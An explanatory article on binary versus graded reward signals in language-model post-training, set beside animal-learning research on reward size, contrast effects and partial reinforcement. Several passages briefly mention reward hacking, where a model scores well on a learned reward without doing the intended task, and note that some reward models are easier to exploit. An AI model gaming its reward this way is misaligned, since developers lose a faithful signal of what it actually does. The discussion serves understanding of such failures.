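# Binary and graded reward signals and what each teaches a learning system

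## What are binary and graded rewards, and how does a language model learn from them?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A graded reward can take many values, so it can also rank some failures above others and some successes above others. Developers of language models use both kinds in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Psychologists gave both kinds to animals and people long before that.

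### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and has ten tests for it. The model writes four answers. The developer scores each answer in two ways, first as pass or fail and then by the share of tests it passes. Under each method, the developer subtracts the average of the four scores from each score.

| Answer | Tests passed | Binary reward | Minus average | Graded reward | Minus average |
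|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 10 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +0.525 |
| Wrong on lists of even length | 7 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.7 | +0.225 |
| Returns the mean | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.275 |
| Does not run | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0 | −0.475 |

The binary scores separate only the correct function from the three wrong ones, so a near miss scores the same as a program that does not run. The graded scores also rank the failures. However, the function that fails on even-length lists scores above the average, so training makes it more likely despite its bug. If the other three answers had all been correct, the average would have been 0.925 and the same function would have scored 0.225 below it, so training would have made it less likely.

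Without the correct answer, the three remaining binary scores are all 0, and so is their average, so the learner has nothing to learn from. The graded scores still differ (+0.4, −0.1 and −0.3).

### From a score to a change in the model

The model in training is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where an agent starts out behaving at random and often receives a reward at every step. A language model starts with strong abilities, and developers usually treat its whole response as one action with one reward.

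Policy gradient methods turn that reward into a change in the model's weights. In the simplest form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the sampled response, $r(x,y)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to that response. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that $y$ becomes more likely. The baseline $b$ is the score to beat. Reward minus baseline is the advantage: if it is positive the response becomes more likely, if negative less likely, and its size sets how strong the push is. For training on agent tasks, the developers of the Chinese open-weight model described in *GLM-5* (2026) take the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt as the baseline, which is the subtraction in the table above. (Group Relative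 Policy Optimization, or GRPO, also rescales the differences within the group.)

Every token in a response, roughly every word fragment, gets the same reward, so a score of 0.7 doesn't show where the bug is. The usual terms "sparse" and "dense" can be misleading here. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call binary rewards sparse and learned scores dense, but in their setting each is given once per response.

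Developers often also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was when this training began. A larger coefficient on the penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point and limits how much it can change to increase reward.

### Rewards from a check

A verifier is a program that computes a reward by checking the response. For mathematics, it typically extracts the final answer, simplifies it and compares it with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes 2,847 training problems from past programming competitions. The verifier compiles the model's C++ program, runs it on the problem's tests, and gives 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Under that rule, the median function that passes seven out of ten tests earns 0.

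Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert (2026), in a set of lecture slides titled *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, labels the RLVR reward "exact". That label fits code with good tests, but it can overstate the accuracy of rewards in mathematics, where one correct answer can be written in many ways. Tao and colleagues ran several checkers on 750 responses to 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. The strictest rule-based checker accepted only 10% of the correct responses and 0.3% of the wrong ones. The best accepted 68% of the correct responses and no wrong ones. Because of how the problems were chosen, these figures are closer to a worst case than to an average, but checkers like these can easily give a reward of 0 to a correct answer in an unexpected format.

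Some developers respond by having a language model compare the answers. NVIDIA did this for mathematics and science when it trained a reasoning specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun reports that model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based one by 2.0% on average on science and mathematics tasks, over 450 training steps. The reward still comes from checking the answer, but the check now relies on a neural network, so any errors the network makes can affect the reward.

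### Rewards from preferences

Much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program and a spacecraft's descent to the lunar surface. Another describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, and most people would choose the second for a six-year-old, but few could write down the rule they used.

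A reward model turns choices of this kind into a score for any response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which gives each item a hidden strength and takes an item's chance of winning to be its share of the pair's combined strength. If the strength is $e^{r}$, the chance that people choose response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ is

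$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

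If the two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance that the chosen one is preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the reward model strongly on pairs it ranks incorrectly and barely at all on pairs it already ranks correctly.

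In this way, binary human choices become a graded score. The rocket answer's score of 3.1 comes from fitting the formula to many of these choices, not from a person rating it. The formula fits them only if the kinds of responses that people prefer to most alternatives get high scores.

Only the differences between these scores matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so zero is not a pass mark, and a single score does not show whether a response is good. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. If every annotator slightly prefers a tidier layout, the formula implies a large gap. This can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

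Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is policy gradient training on such a score. Lambert notes that AI systems now supply much of the feedback, so the name is slightly out of date.

### How fine the signal is, and where it comes from

Whether a reward is binary or graded is one choice. Whether it comes from a check or from a preference is another. Together they give four kinds of reward:

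| | From a check | From a preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Binary** | Exact answer match: 1 if the final answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | A user's thumbs up or thumbs down |
| **Graded** | Share of unit tests passed | Reward-model score |

Developers can convert binary signals into graded ones, and the reverse. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model turns binary choices into graded scores, and applying a cut-off turns graded scores into binary ones. Tao and colleagues tried cut-offs on a reward model for mathematics, counting every response above a given score as correct. A low cut-off accepted 92% of the correct responses and 46% of the wrong ones, while a high cut-off accepted 62% and 18%. None of the rule-based checkers accepted more than 2% of the wrong responses. Making the learned score binary did not make it as reliable as a rule, because its errors come from how it was learned, not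 from how many values it can take.

Most RLVR belongs in the top left cell and most RLHF in the bottom right, so they differ in both the number of reward values and the source of those values, and usually in the tasks too. Lambert lists over-optimization (pushing a proxy so far that it stops tracking the real goal) as the main challenge of RLHF, and generalization across tasks as the main challenge of RLVR. We can't tell from this contrast whether over-optimization comes from having many values or from learning them from people's choices.

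Holding the model and the tasks fixed doesn't isolate the effect of grading if the rewards also come from different sources. Tao and colleagues trained the same base model once with only the reward model and once with only the rule-based verifier. On hard-to-verify problems, it scored 54.6 with the reward model and 57.1 with the verifier, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gap is due to the grading and how much to the source. A clean test of grading would use the same unit tests for both runs, rewarding the model only for passing all of them in one run and for the share it passes in the other.

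### How developers mix rewards in 2026

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checks or rubrics as "now a standard stage of post-training". A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges a response on each criterion, and the developer combines the verdicts into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks, though with a strong dependence on the judge. Rubrics fit neither column of the table well because the criteria resemble a check but the verdicts are a model's opinion.

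Most public detail about training comes from developers who release their models' weights. Lambert points out that the makers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not published their full training process.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses rules or test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional reward model, which produces a single learned score, with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates a response by generating text. The policy itself is the generative reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train its judging alongside its answering. The *GLM-5* team combines rules, a conventional reward model and a generative one. The team reasons that the conventional model's score is less noisy than a generative judge's but easier to exploit.

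Other teams add the signals together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a binary check covers part of the data. The Qwen team weights the judge's score and the check nine to one, and calls the check an objective anchor against reward hacking. If the ratio is a plain weighted sum, passing the check raises the reward only about as much as half a point on the judge's average.

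*AgentOmnia* (2026) converts both rule-based and rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1, so a judgement based on many criteria becomes a pass or a fail. StepFun's rubric judge for research reports has three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied and unsatisfied.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes RLVR followed by RLHF as a separate stage. By October, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA ran both together and sent each sample to the verifier or reward model that suited it. It then trained several specialists and distilled them into one model. The video specialist got a binary reward for multiple-choice questions and a graded one for tracking objects across frames, both computed by fixed rules. The binary reward also included some grading by length, since a correct answer lost up to 5% of its reward if the reasoning before it exceeded 1,024 tokens.

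### The vocabulary of animal learning

In animal research, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, such as a food pellet after a rat presses a lever. Pellet or no pellet is a binary reward, and the number of pellets is a graded one. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that decides which responses earn a reward and when, such as every press, every tenth press, or the first press after a minute. Extinction is the decline of the learned response after the reward stops. These terms apply fairly well to language models, but intermittent rewards can have a different cause. A rat on a partial schedule can press the lever correctly and still get nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in four is also rewarded only a quarter of the time, but an accurate verifier rewards every correct answer and gives zeros only to wrong ones.

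## How do the size of a reward and the contrast with earlier rewards change animal behaviour?

Most experiments on reward size compare groups of animals, with each group receiving a fixed amount. A rat that finds 16 pellets at the end of an alley every day has no experience of other amounts, so for that rat the reward is either 16 pellets or nothing. An individual animal receives a graded reward only when the experimenter changes the amount, and even then the amount rarely depends on how well the animal performed. By contrast, the share of unit tests that a program passes rises as the program gets better. The animal experiments therefore show a good deal about how animals value rewards of different sizes, but much less about whether partial credit teaches them to perform better.

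### Crespi's runway

In 1942 the American psychologist Leo Crespi reported on hungry rats that ran down an alley for food. Different groups found between one and 256 small pellets at the end, and rats with larger rewards ran faster. After about 20 runs, Crespi switched several groups to 16 pellets. The rats switched from 256 pellets soon ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16, and the rats switched from one pellet ran faster than those that had always received 16.

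Crespi called these results depression and elation. Psychologists now call them successive negative contrast and successive positive contrast. In both cases, the animal's behaviour overshoots the level seen in animals that have only ever had the new reward. A rat whose reward shrinks shows negative contrast if it slows to below the speed of a rat that has always had the smaller reward. According to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, Elliott had already found the negative effect in 1928 by changing the kind of food. Rats switched from bran mash to sunflower seeds ran more slowly, and entered more blind alleys in a maze, than rats that had only ever had seeds.

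Later experimenters reproduced the negative effect much more easily than the positive one. One reason is that rats running for a large reward may already be close to their top speed, which leaves the upshifted rats no room to overtake them. The psychologist Kenneth Spence also objected that Crespi's comparison rats were still getting faster when the shift came, so some of the "elation" could be ordinary improvement with practice. *Magnitude of reward in selective learning* reports both kinds of contrast in rats moved between rewards of 20 and 97 milligrams, but those rats had not reached a steady speed either, so the same doubt applies.

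### Learning more, or trying harder

Crespi's experiments suggest that a bigger reward makes an animal work harder at something it already knows, rather than learn more from each trial. When the reward size shifted, his rats changed speed within a few runs, although they had nothing new to learn about the alley.

Spence and Clark Hull, whose theories dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s, held that reward size acts through motivation, but that this motivation is itself a learned habit, a conditioned form of eating. In their view, a large reward gives the rat more practice at eating on each trial, so the habit grows faster. With enough trials, rats given a small reward should catch up. In *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses*, some rats got 500 milligrams of food on every run and others got 45. Over the first four days, the rats given more food were clearly faster, but later in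 training the two groups hardly differed. That fits the prediction, though with about two dozen rats, the experiment could easily have missed a modest lasting difference.

Changing the reward after training isolates performance more directly. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, trained 24 rats to touch a screen for food and then raised the number of touches needed for each successive reward until the rats gave up. The same rats reached a higher number on a day when each reward was three pellets than on a day when it was one. They had already learned the task, so the extra pellets must have increased their effort.

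Larger rewards do not always increase responding, however. In *Differential activation of amygdala Arc expression*, rats that earned one pellet at a time pressed a lever more than rats that earned ten, perhaps because ten pellets take longer to eat and are more filling.

Animals can also retain something they have learned about reward size after their behaviour stops showing it. Rats moved from a large to a small reward soon run at the same speed as rats that have only ever received the small one. But *Reward magnitude shifts* reports that when both groups were then given the large reward, the rats that had received it before sped up faster.

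### The sucrose test

The standard modern test uses drinking instead of running. *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* (Papini, 2014) describes the typical design, in which a rat gets 32% sugar solution for ten daily sessions and then 4% for five more, while a control rat gets 4% throughout. After the switch both rats drink the same liquid, so any difference between them must come from their histories.

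Clarkson, Leach and colleagues (2020) ran this test in both directions on 64 mice, with a separate control group for each direction (*Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*).

| Group | First 10 days | Next 8 days | Bursts of licking after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downshifted | 32% | 4% | Shorter than in the 4% control |
| Control | 4% | 4% | Comparison for the downshift |
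| Upshifted | 4% | 32% | Longer than in the 32% control |
| Control | 32% | 32% | Comparison for the upshift |

The study measured the number of licks before a pause of half a second or more, which researchers take as a sign of how much an animal likes a solution. Total intake would have been misleading, since the mice drank more of the weak solution, probably because the strong one filled them up.

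The experiment is good evidence for positive contrast, because the control mice's licking had levelled off before the switch. Oddly, the strong solution produced longer bursts of licking before the switch when all the mice were analysed together, but the difference was not reliable in every pair of groups. Clarkson and colleagues also handled half of the mice by the tail, which makes mice anxious. In those mice, negative contrast lasted through the second four days, but in mice carried in a tunnel it had disappeared by then. Handling made no such difference to positive contrast.

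A reward-reduction test can't show contrast without an unshifted control group, which receives the smaller reward from the start. Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition*, cut a milk reward from 0.5 to 0.1 litres for all their calves. The calves took longer to approach the bottle over the three trials of each day. Since the study had no such control group, that slowing could be contrast or the normal response to a small drink.

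### Which animals show it

In rats, contrast depends on which behaviour is measured as well as on the reward. Papini describes an experiment by Flaherty and Caprio in which rats ran down an alley to drink sugar solution. When the concentration was cut, the rats showed strong contrast in their licking but none in their running. Papini calls this one of the most puzzling results in the field, unexplained since the 1960s. Lesions of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, also affected the two behaviours differently. They abolished contrast in running near the goal but had no detectable effect on contrast in licking.

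Other species vary too. Most of these results come from Papini's review, and the toads from *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*.

| Animal | Change in reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Opossums | 32% to 4% sugar | Contrast, which grew over four downshifts |
| Rhesus monkeys | Hidden banana swapped for lettuce | Often refused the lettuce and turned aggressive |
| Starlings | Mealworms to turkey crumbs | Contrast in eating |
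| Pigeons | 15 pellets to 1 | Adjustment without contrast |
| Toads | 1,280 to 80 seconds of access to water | Adjustment without contrast |
| Goldfish | Large or preferred food to a lesser one | Gradual adjustment or none |

The pigeons and toads performed better for the larger reward, so they could tell the two amounts apart. Starlings show contrast and rats that run for sugar do not, which is evidence against the effect being specific to mammals. The pigeon experiment measured pecking for food, while the starling experiment measured eating, so pigeons might also show contrast if someone measured how they eat.

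### Contrast between two signals

Contrast can also occur between two rewards that alternate, an effect called behavioural contrast. In 1961 George Reynolds trained pigeons to peck a key that was sometimes red and sometimes green, with food coming at the same average rate under both colours. When he stopped the food under one colour, the pigeons pecked less at that colour and more at the other, even though the food rate under the other colour had not changed.

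Additivity theory explains the extra pecking at the unchanged colour without assuming that the birds were responding to it as the better of the two. Pigeons peck to earn food, but they also peck at things that signal food, whether or not the pecking earns anything. Once only one colour signals food, the second kind of pecking adds to the first. The experiment in *Stimulus-Reinforcer Contingencies And Local Behavioral Contrast* separated the two kinds by putting the signal on its own key. When food stopped in the other part of the schedule, pecking at the signal key increased, most of all just after the changeover, while pecking at the food-earning key barely changed. So at least some of the contrast in pigeons is extra pecking at a signal and doesn't show that the birds value the food more.

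### Frustration and its rivals

Abram Amsel proposed the best-known theory of negative contrast. In his theory, an animal that gets less reward than it expected, or none, enters an unpleasant state called primary frustration. Places and signals that precede the disappointment then come to evoke frustration too, and this anticipatory frustration interferes with the animal's approach to the goal.

Under the theory, a disappointed animal can become more vigorous at first. Rats that usually found 8 pellets at the end of one alley ran faster down a second alley when the first held fewer, and the increase was largest, at 26%, when it held none. In *Individual Differences in Frustrative Nonreward Behavior for Sucrose in Rats*, rats held down the lever an average of 0.16 seconds longer when the reward was cut from four pellets to one mid-session than in an earlier session with four throughout. Papini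 reports a similar effect in human babies who could move a hanging mobile by kicking. They kicked and cried more when experimenters reduced it from ten pieces to two. If a smaller reward only weakened the behaviour, these changes should all have gone the other way.

John Capaldi proposed a rival to Amsel's explanation that did not involve emotion. He argued that an animal's memory of one trial's outcome is part of the situation in which it makes its next run, so a changed reward changes that situation. In *Performance to varied reward following continuous reward training in the runway*, Calef, Hopkins and colleagues (1973) moved rats from a constant large reward to a mixture of large and small ones. On Capaldi's account, a rat that has just had a large reward is in a familiar situation and should run as well as before. The rats ran more slowly after large rewards as well as small ones, which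 favours Amsel's explanation.

Charles Flaherty, who did much of the work with sugar solutions, agreed that emotion matters but thought it came later. In his account, the rat first detects that the new solution is worse and searches for the old one, and only then becomes distressed. The two theories differ on the first day after the switch. Flaherty found that a benzodiazepine, a drug that reduces anxiety, weakened contrast on the second day but not on the first, when the rats were already drinking less than the controls. Frustration is probably not the whole cause of contrast, since the effect appears before the drug can reduce it.

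Anticipatory contrast is also difficult to explain by frustration. A rat that gets 4% sugar solution each day shortly before a 32% solution learns to drink less of the first. Papini finds no evidence that benzodiazepines alter this effect, although the solutions are the same. Frustration also can't explain positive contrast, because nothing disappoints the animal.

### Reward size and extinction

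The largest possible downshift is to no reward. Stewart Hulse in 1958 and Allan Wagner in 1961 gave animals either large or small food rewards, on either every run or only about half of the runs, and then stopped the food.

| | Food on every run | Food on about half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Large reward** | Rats gave up sooner | Rats kept running longer |
| **Small reward** | Rats kept running longer | Rats gave up sooner |

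(The comparisons run down each column.) So a large reward on every run makes rats run vigorously while it lasts, but it can also make them give up sooner once it stops. One possible reason, from Amsel's theory, is that a rat that expects more is more frustrated by an empty goal box. Another is that a change from a large reward to nothing is easier to notice than a change from a small one. Both reasons apply less strongly to a rat on the partial schedule, which has often found the box empty and later found food. The next section explains why that experience makes behaviour last.

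The left-hand column does not hold for every animal or every response. Papini describes an experiment in which pigeons ran once a day for either 5 grams of grain or 1 gram. Among birds fed on every run, those given 5 grams kept running longer after the food stopped. Birds given 5 grams on half of their runs hardly slowed down over twenty unrewarded runs. Male quail also kept running longer after finding eight females at the end of the alley than after finding one. In the toads, reward size made no difference to extinction. In *Reinforcement history and the extinction of conditioned salivary response*, Wagner, Siegel and colleagues found that dogs given larger meals kept salivating more to a food signal. Dogs don't salivate to earn the food, which may be why salivation follows a different rule from running.

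Varied reward sizes also affect persistence. Rats and pigeons both took longer to give up after an unpredictable mixture of large and small rewards than after a constant reward, though the rats' constant reward was a small one. The mixture is the closest these experiments come to giving one animal graded rewards, and every run in it still earned some reward.

### Value relative to context in the brain

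Research on dopamine offers a possible mechanism for some of these effects. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. A simple learning rule uses this difference, the prediction error, to update the predicted value $V$ after a reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the prediction. If the value is sugar concentration and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a switch from 32% to 4% moves the prediction from 32 to 18, then 11, then 7.5. It approaches 4 but never drops below it. The rule therefore accounts for the adjustment that pigeons and toads show, but not for contrast, where the animal's response falls below the control's. To produce contrast, the response must depend on the disappointment as well as the new value.

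Dopamine neurons also adapt to the range of rewards available. In 2005 Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz showed monkeys pictures that each signalled two equally likely amounts of liquid. The same 0.15 millilitres raised the neurons' firing when the alternative was 0.05 and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5. The change in firing was about as large when the two amounts were close together as when they were far apart. The neurons' response therefore depended on whether the monkey received the larger or smaller amount, and little on how much liquid that was.

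Webber, Mankin and Cromwell (2016), in *Striatal Activity and Reward Relativity*, looked for contrast in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Ten rats worked for one, two or four pellets. The experimenters compared a neuron's response to a reward when it was the only one in the session with its response when the session also included a larger or smaller one. Some responses changed in the direction of contrast, and these depended strongly on the previous trial's reward. Others changed in the opposite direction, as if the value of one reward had spread to the other. The striatum therefore carries several kinds of relative signal, and recordings alone can't show which of them drives behaviour.

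People make measurable mistakes because of relative coding. In 2021 Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri published experiments in which people learned by trial and error to choose between pairs of symbols. In one pair, the symbols paid 10 points with a probability of 75% or 25%. In another, they paid 1 point with the same probabilities. A learner that adapts to the range rescales each outcome by the best and worst results available in that pair:

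$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

| Symbol | Average points | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Within each pair, the rescaled values correctly identify the better symbol, and they make the 1-point pair as easy to learn as the 10-point pair. GRPO rescales rewards within a group of responses in a similar way. But when the experimenters made new pairs from the old symbols, people tended to choose a symbol worth 0.75 points on average, which had been the better symbol in its old pair, over one worth 2.5. Palminteri and colleagues had reported a related effect with gains and losses in 2015, in which avoiding a loss came to act like a reward.

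Across the versions of the 2021 experiment, people adapted more fully to the range of rewards when the task was easier, so they made more of these errors when the symbols were put into new pairs.

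## Why does behaviour rewarded only some of the time often last longer?

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner catalogued how animals, mostly pigeons, behave when only some of their correct responses earn a reward. On a continuous schedule, every correct response earns one. The other basic schedules are ratio schedules, which require a number of responses, and interval schedules, which require a wait. Either requirement can be fixed or vary around an average.

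| Schedule | What earns a reward | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every response | Steady, apart from breaks to eat |
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth response, for example | A pause after each reward, then a fast, even run |
| Variable ratio | On average every tenth response | Very fast, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first response after one minute | Almost none at first, then faster and faster |
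| Variable interval | The first response after a wait that averages one minute | Steady, but slower than on a variable ratio |

The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* reports that pigeons peck several hundred times a minute on variable-ratio schedules, while even 100 is high on variable-interval schedules. One reason is that faster pecking brings food sooner on a ratio schedule but makes little difference on an interval schedule. To get a rat to press a lever 300 times per pellet, an experimenter starts with a small number of presses and raises it gradually.

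The schedule also affects how long an animal keeps responding after the rewards stop. Responses rewarded only some of the time often take longer to extinguish than responses rewarded every time, a finding called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Animals also usually take longer to give up after a high ratio of responses to rewards than after a low one, and after a variable schedule than after a fixed one with the same average.

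### The first experiments

In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys trained students to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. One group got the puff on all 96 trials, and a second group got it on a random half of 96 trials. A third group had only 48 trials but got a puff on every one, so it received as many puffs as the second group. All three groups learned to blink about equally well. Once the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the light much longer than the other two.

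O. H. Mowrer and Helen Jones found a similar result with food in 1945. They trained rats to press a lever on fixed ratios from one to four, then stopped the food and counted presses.

| Presses per pellet in training | Presses after the food stopped | Presses divided by the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 | 188 | 94 |
| 3 | 215 | 72 |
| 4 | 272 | 68 |

The rats that had needed four presses per pellet pressed more than twice as often as the rats that had needed one. But Mowrer and Jones pointed out that a rat trained this way may treat four presses as a single response. Counted that way, the rats that had needed four presses made fewer responses than the rats that had needed one.

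The effect is hard to explain if each reward strengthens a response and each missing reward weakens it. Under the prediction-error rule from the previous section, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a reward worth 1, training brings the predicted value close to 1 if every trial is rewarded, and to about 0.5 if half of them are. If the animal stops responding once the value falls below 0.2, it stops after 16 unrewarded trials when every training trial was rewarded, but after about 9 when half were, which is the opposite of the effect. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, describe the effect as a challenge to many theories that tie the likelihood of a response to the strength of an association.

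### Noticing that the rewards have stopped

Mowrer and Jones also discussed an explanation now called the discrimination hypothesis. A rat on a partial schedule has already made many presses that brought no food, so when the food stops altogether, it takes longer to detect the change than a rat that was fed after every press.

An idealised learner shows how this could work. Suppose it knows that each trial has paid with probability $p$. It starts out thinking that "reward still comes with probability $p$" and "reward has stopped" are equally likely, and it quits when the odds reach 100 to 1 that reward has stopped. If reward has stopped, a run of $n$ unrewarded trials is certain. If it hasn't, such a run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The odds that reward has stopped are therefore $1/(1-p)^n$, and they reach 100 when

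$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Probability of reward in training | Unrewarded trials before quitting | Rewards missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |

The second column is rounded up to whole trials, and the third is that number times $p$. At $p = 0.25$, the response persists because 16 failures in a row would still happen by chance slightly more than once in 100 times. The response is no stronger than at $p = 0.9$, and the learner has no feelings about the reward.

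Real animals persist for much longer than this learner. The rats that Mowrer and Jones had fed after every press pressed 128 more times after the food stopped, whereas the learner would have quit after one. Unlike the learner, a rat can't know that the probability was exactly 1, and pressing takes little effort. It may also start out thinking a change is unlikely. If the learner begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a change, it needs 17 unrewarded trials at $p = 0.5$ instead of 7.

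By the same reasoning, a learner that has often seen reward rates change should give up sooner. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) describes experiments in which animals chose between two variable-interval schedules whose relative rates changed frequently. The animals adjusted to the changes abruptly, and almost as fast as an ideal statistical detector. Intermittent reward should therefore make behaviour most persistent when the probability of reward has been stable.

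Dyal and Sytsma tested the discrimination hypothesis by changing the order of training. Some animals received continuous reward and then partial reward, and others received the reverse order. The animals that finished on partial reward kept responding longer in extinction, when rewards stopped. This fits the hypothesis, because their last phase of training was more like extinction.

However, two experiments from 1962 show that the similarity between extinction and the last phase of training isn't the whole explanation. Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, and John Theios, working with rats, inserted a block of continuously rewarded trials between partial-reward training and extinction. Animals that had earlier received partial reward still persisted longer than those that had received only continuous reward, although the change to extinction was equally abrupt for both groups. The partial-reward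 animals must have learned something that survived the continuous block.

*Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, reports that exposing animals to unrewarded trials beforehand had no effect on how fast they learned under either a partial or a continuous schedule. This is another difficulty for the idea that similarity between phases hides a change, which predicts that animals used to getting nothing would be slow to notice the start of a partial schedule.

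### Frustration or memory

Amsel's frustration theory offers one account of what the animals learn. A rat on a partial schedule learns to expect frustration as it runs, but because it often keeps running and finds food, that expectation becomes a signal for food. During extinction, the expectation keeps the rat running, whereas it only disrupts a rat without this history. The theory also explains why the effect survives a block of continuous reward, since a rat that isn't frustrated during the block doesn't unlearn its response to frustration. If larger rewards cause more frustration when they are missing, rats should also persist longer after large partial rewards than after small ones, as they did in the experiments described earlier.

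There is independent evidence that missing an expected reward is unpleasant. When Helen Daly stopped feeding rats in a place where they had always found food, the rats learned a new response whose only effect was to let them leave.

Capaldi's sequential theory attributes persistence to memory. If a rat finds food while it remembers several runs without food, that memory becomes a signal for food. In extinction, when food no longer comes, the rat keeps remembering runs without food, so it keeps getting that signal and continues to run. A rat that was fed on every run has learned to run only when it remembers being fed. It soon loses that memory in extinction, so it stops sooner.

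The two theories differ about training that is too short to produce frustration. In one study, by Hug, a missing reward changed rats' behaviour only after at least eight or so rewarded trials. Yet Godbout, Ziff and Capaldi found a partial reinforcement extinction effect after only two to five. An animal might form some expectation before it shows in behaviour, but an experiment by Capaldi and Waters is harder to explain away:

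| Training | What extinction showed |
|---|---|
| 5 rewarded runs | No partial reinforcement effect |
| 10 rewarded runs | No partial reinforcement effect |
| 5 unrewarded runs, then 5 rewarded | Greater persistence |

The rats made the unrewarded runs before they had ever found food in the alley, so the lack of food can't have disappointed them. Capaldi's theory attributes the result to the sixth run, when the rats found food while remembering the five unrewarded runs.

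Under the same theory, the order of rewards matters as well as their number. Suppose two rats each find food on half of their runs. If one rat's unrewarded runs come singly and the other's come three in a row, only the second rat learns to keep going after three unrewarded runs. Unrewarded runs at the end of training should not add to persistence, because no reward follows them.

Capaldi's theory has more trouble explaining the effect when trials are widely spaced, since the memory has to survive the gap. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that rats show the effect with spaced trials under many training conditions. Either rats can recall yesterday's outcome when they return to the alley, or anticipated frustration contributes to the effect. Both mechanisms could operate in the same animal, with memory mattering more in short training and frustration more in long training.

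### Missed rewards and missed trials

In 2000 Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that animals give up once they have missed a certain number of expected rewards. If that number is five, an animal used to a reward on every trial gives up after five unrewarded trials, and an animal used to one reward in ten trials gives up after fifty. Measured by missed rewards, the two animals are equally persistent.

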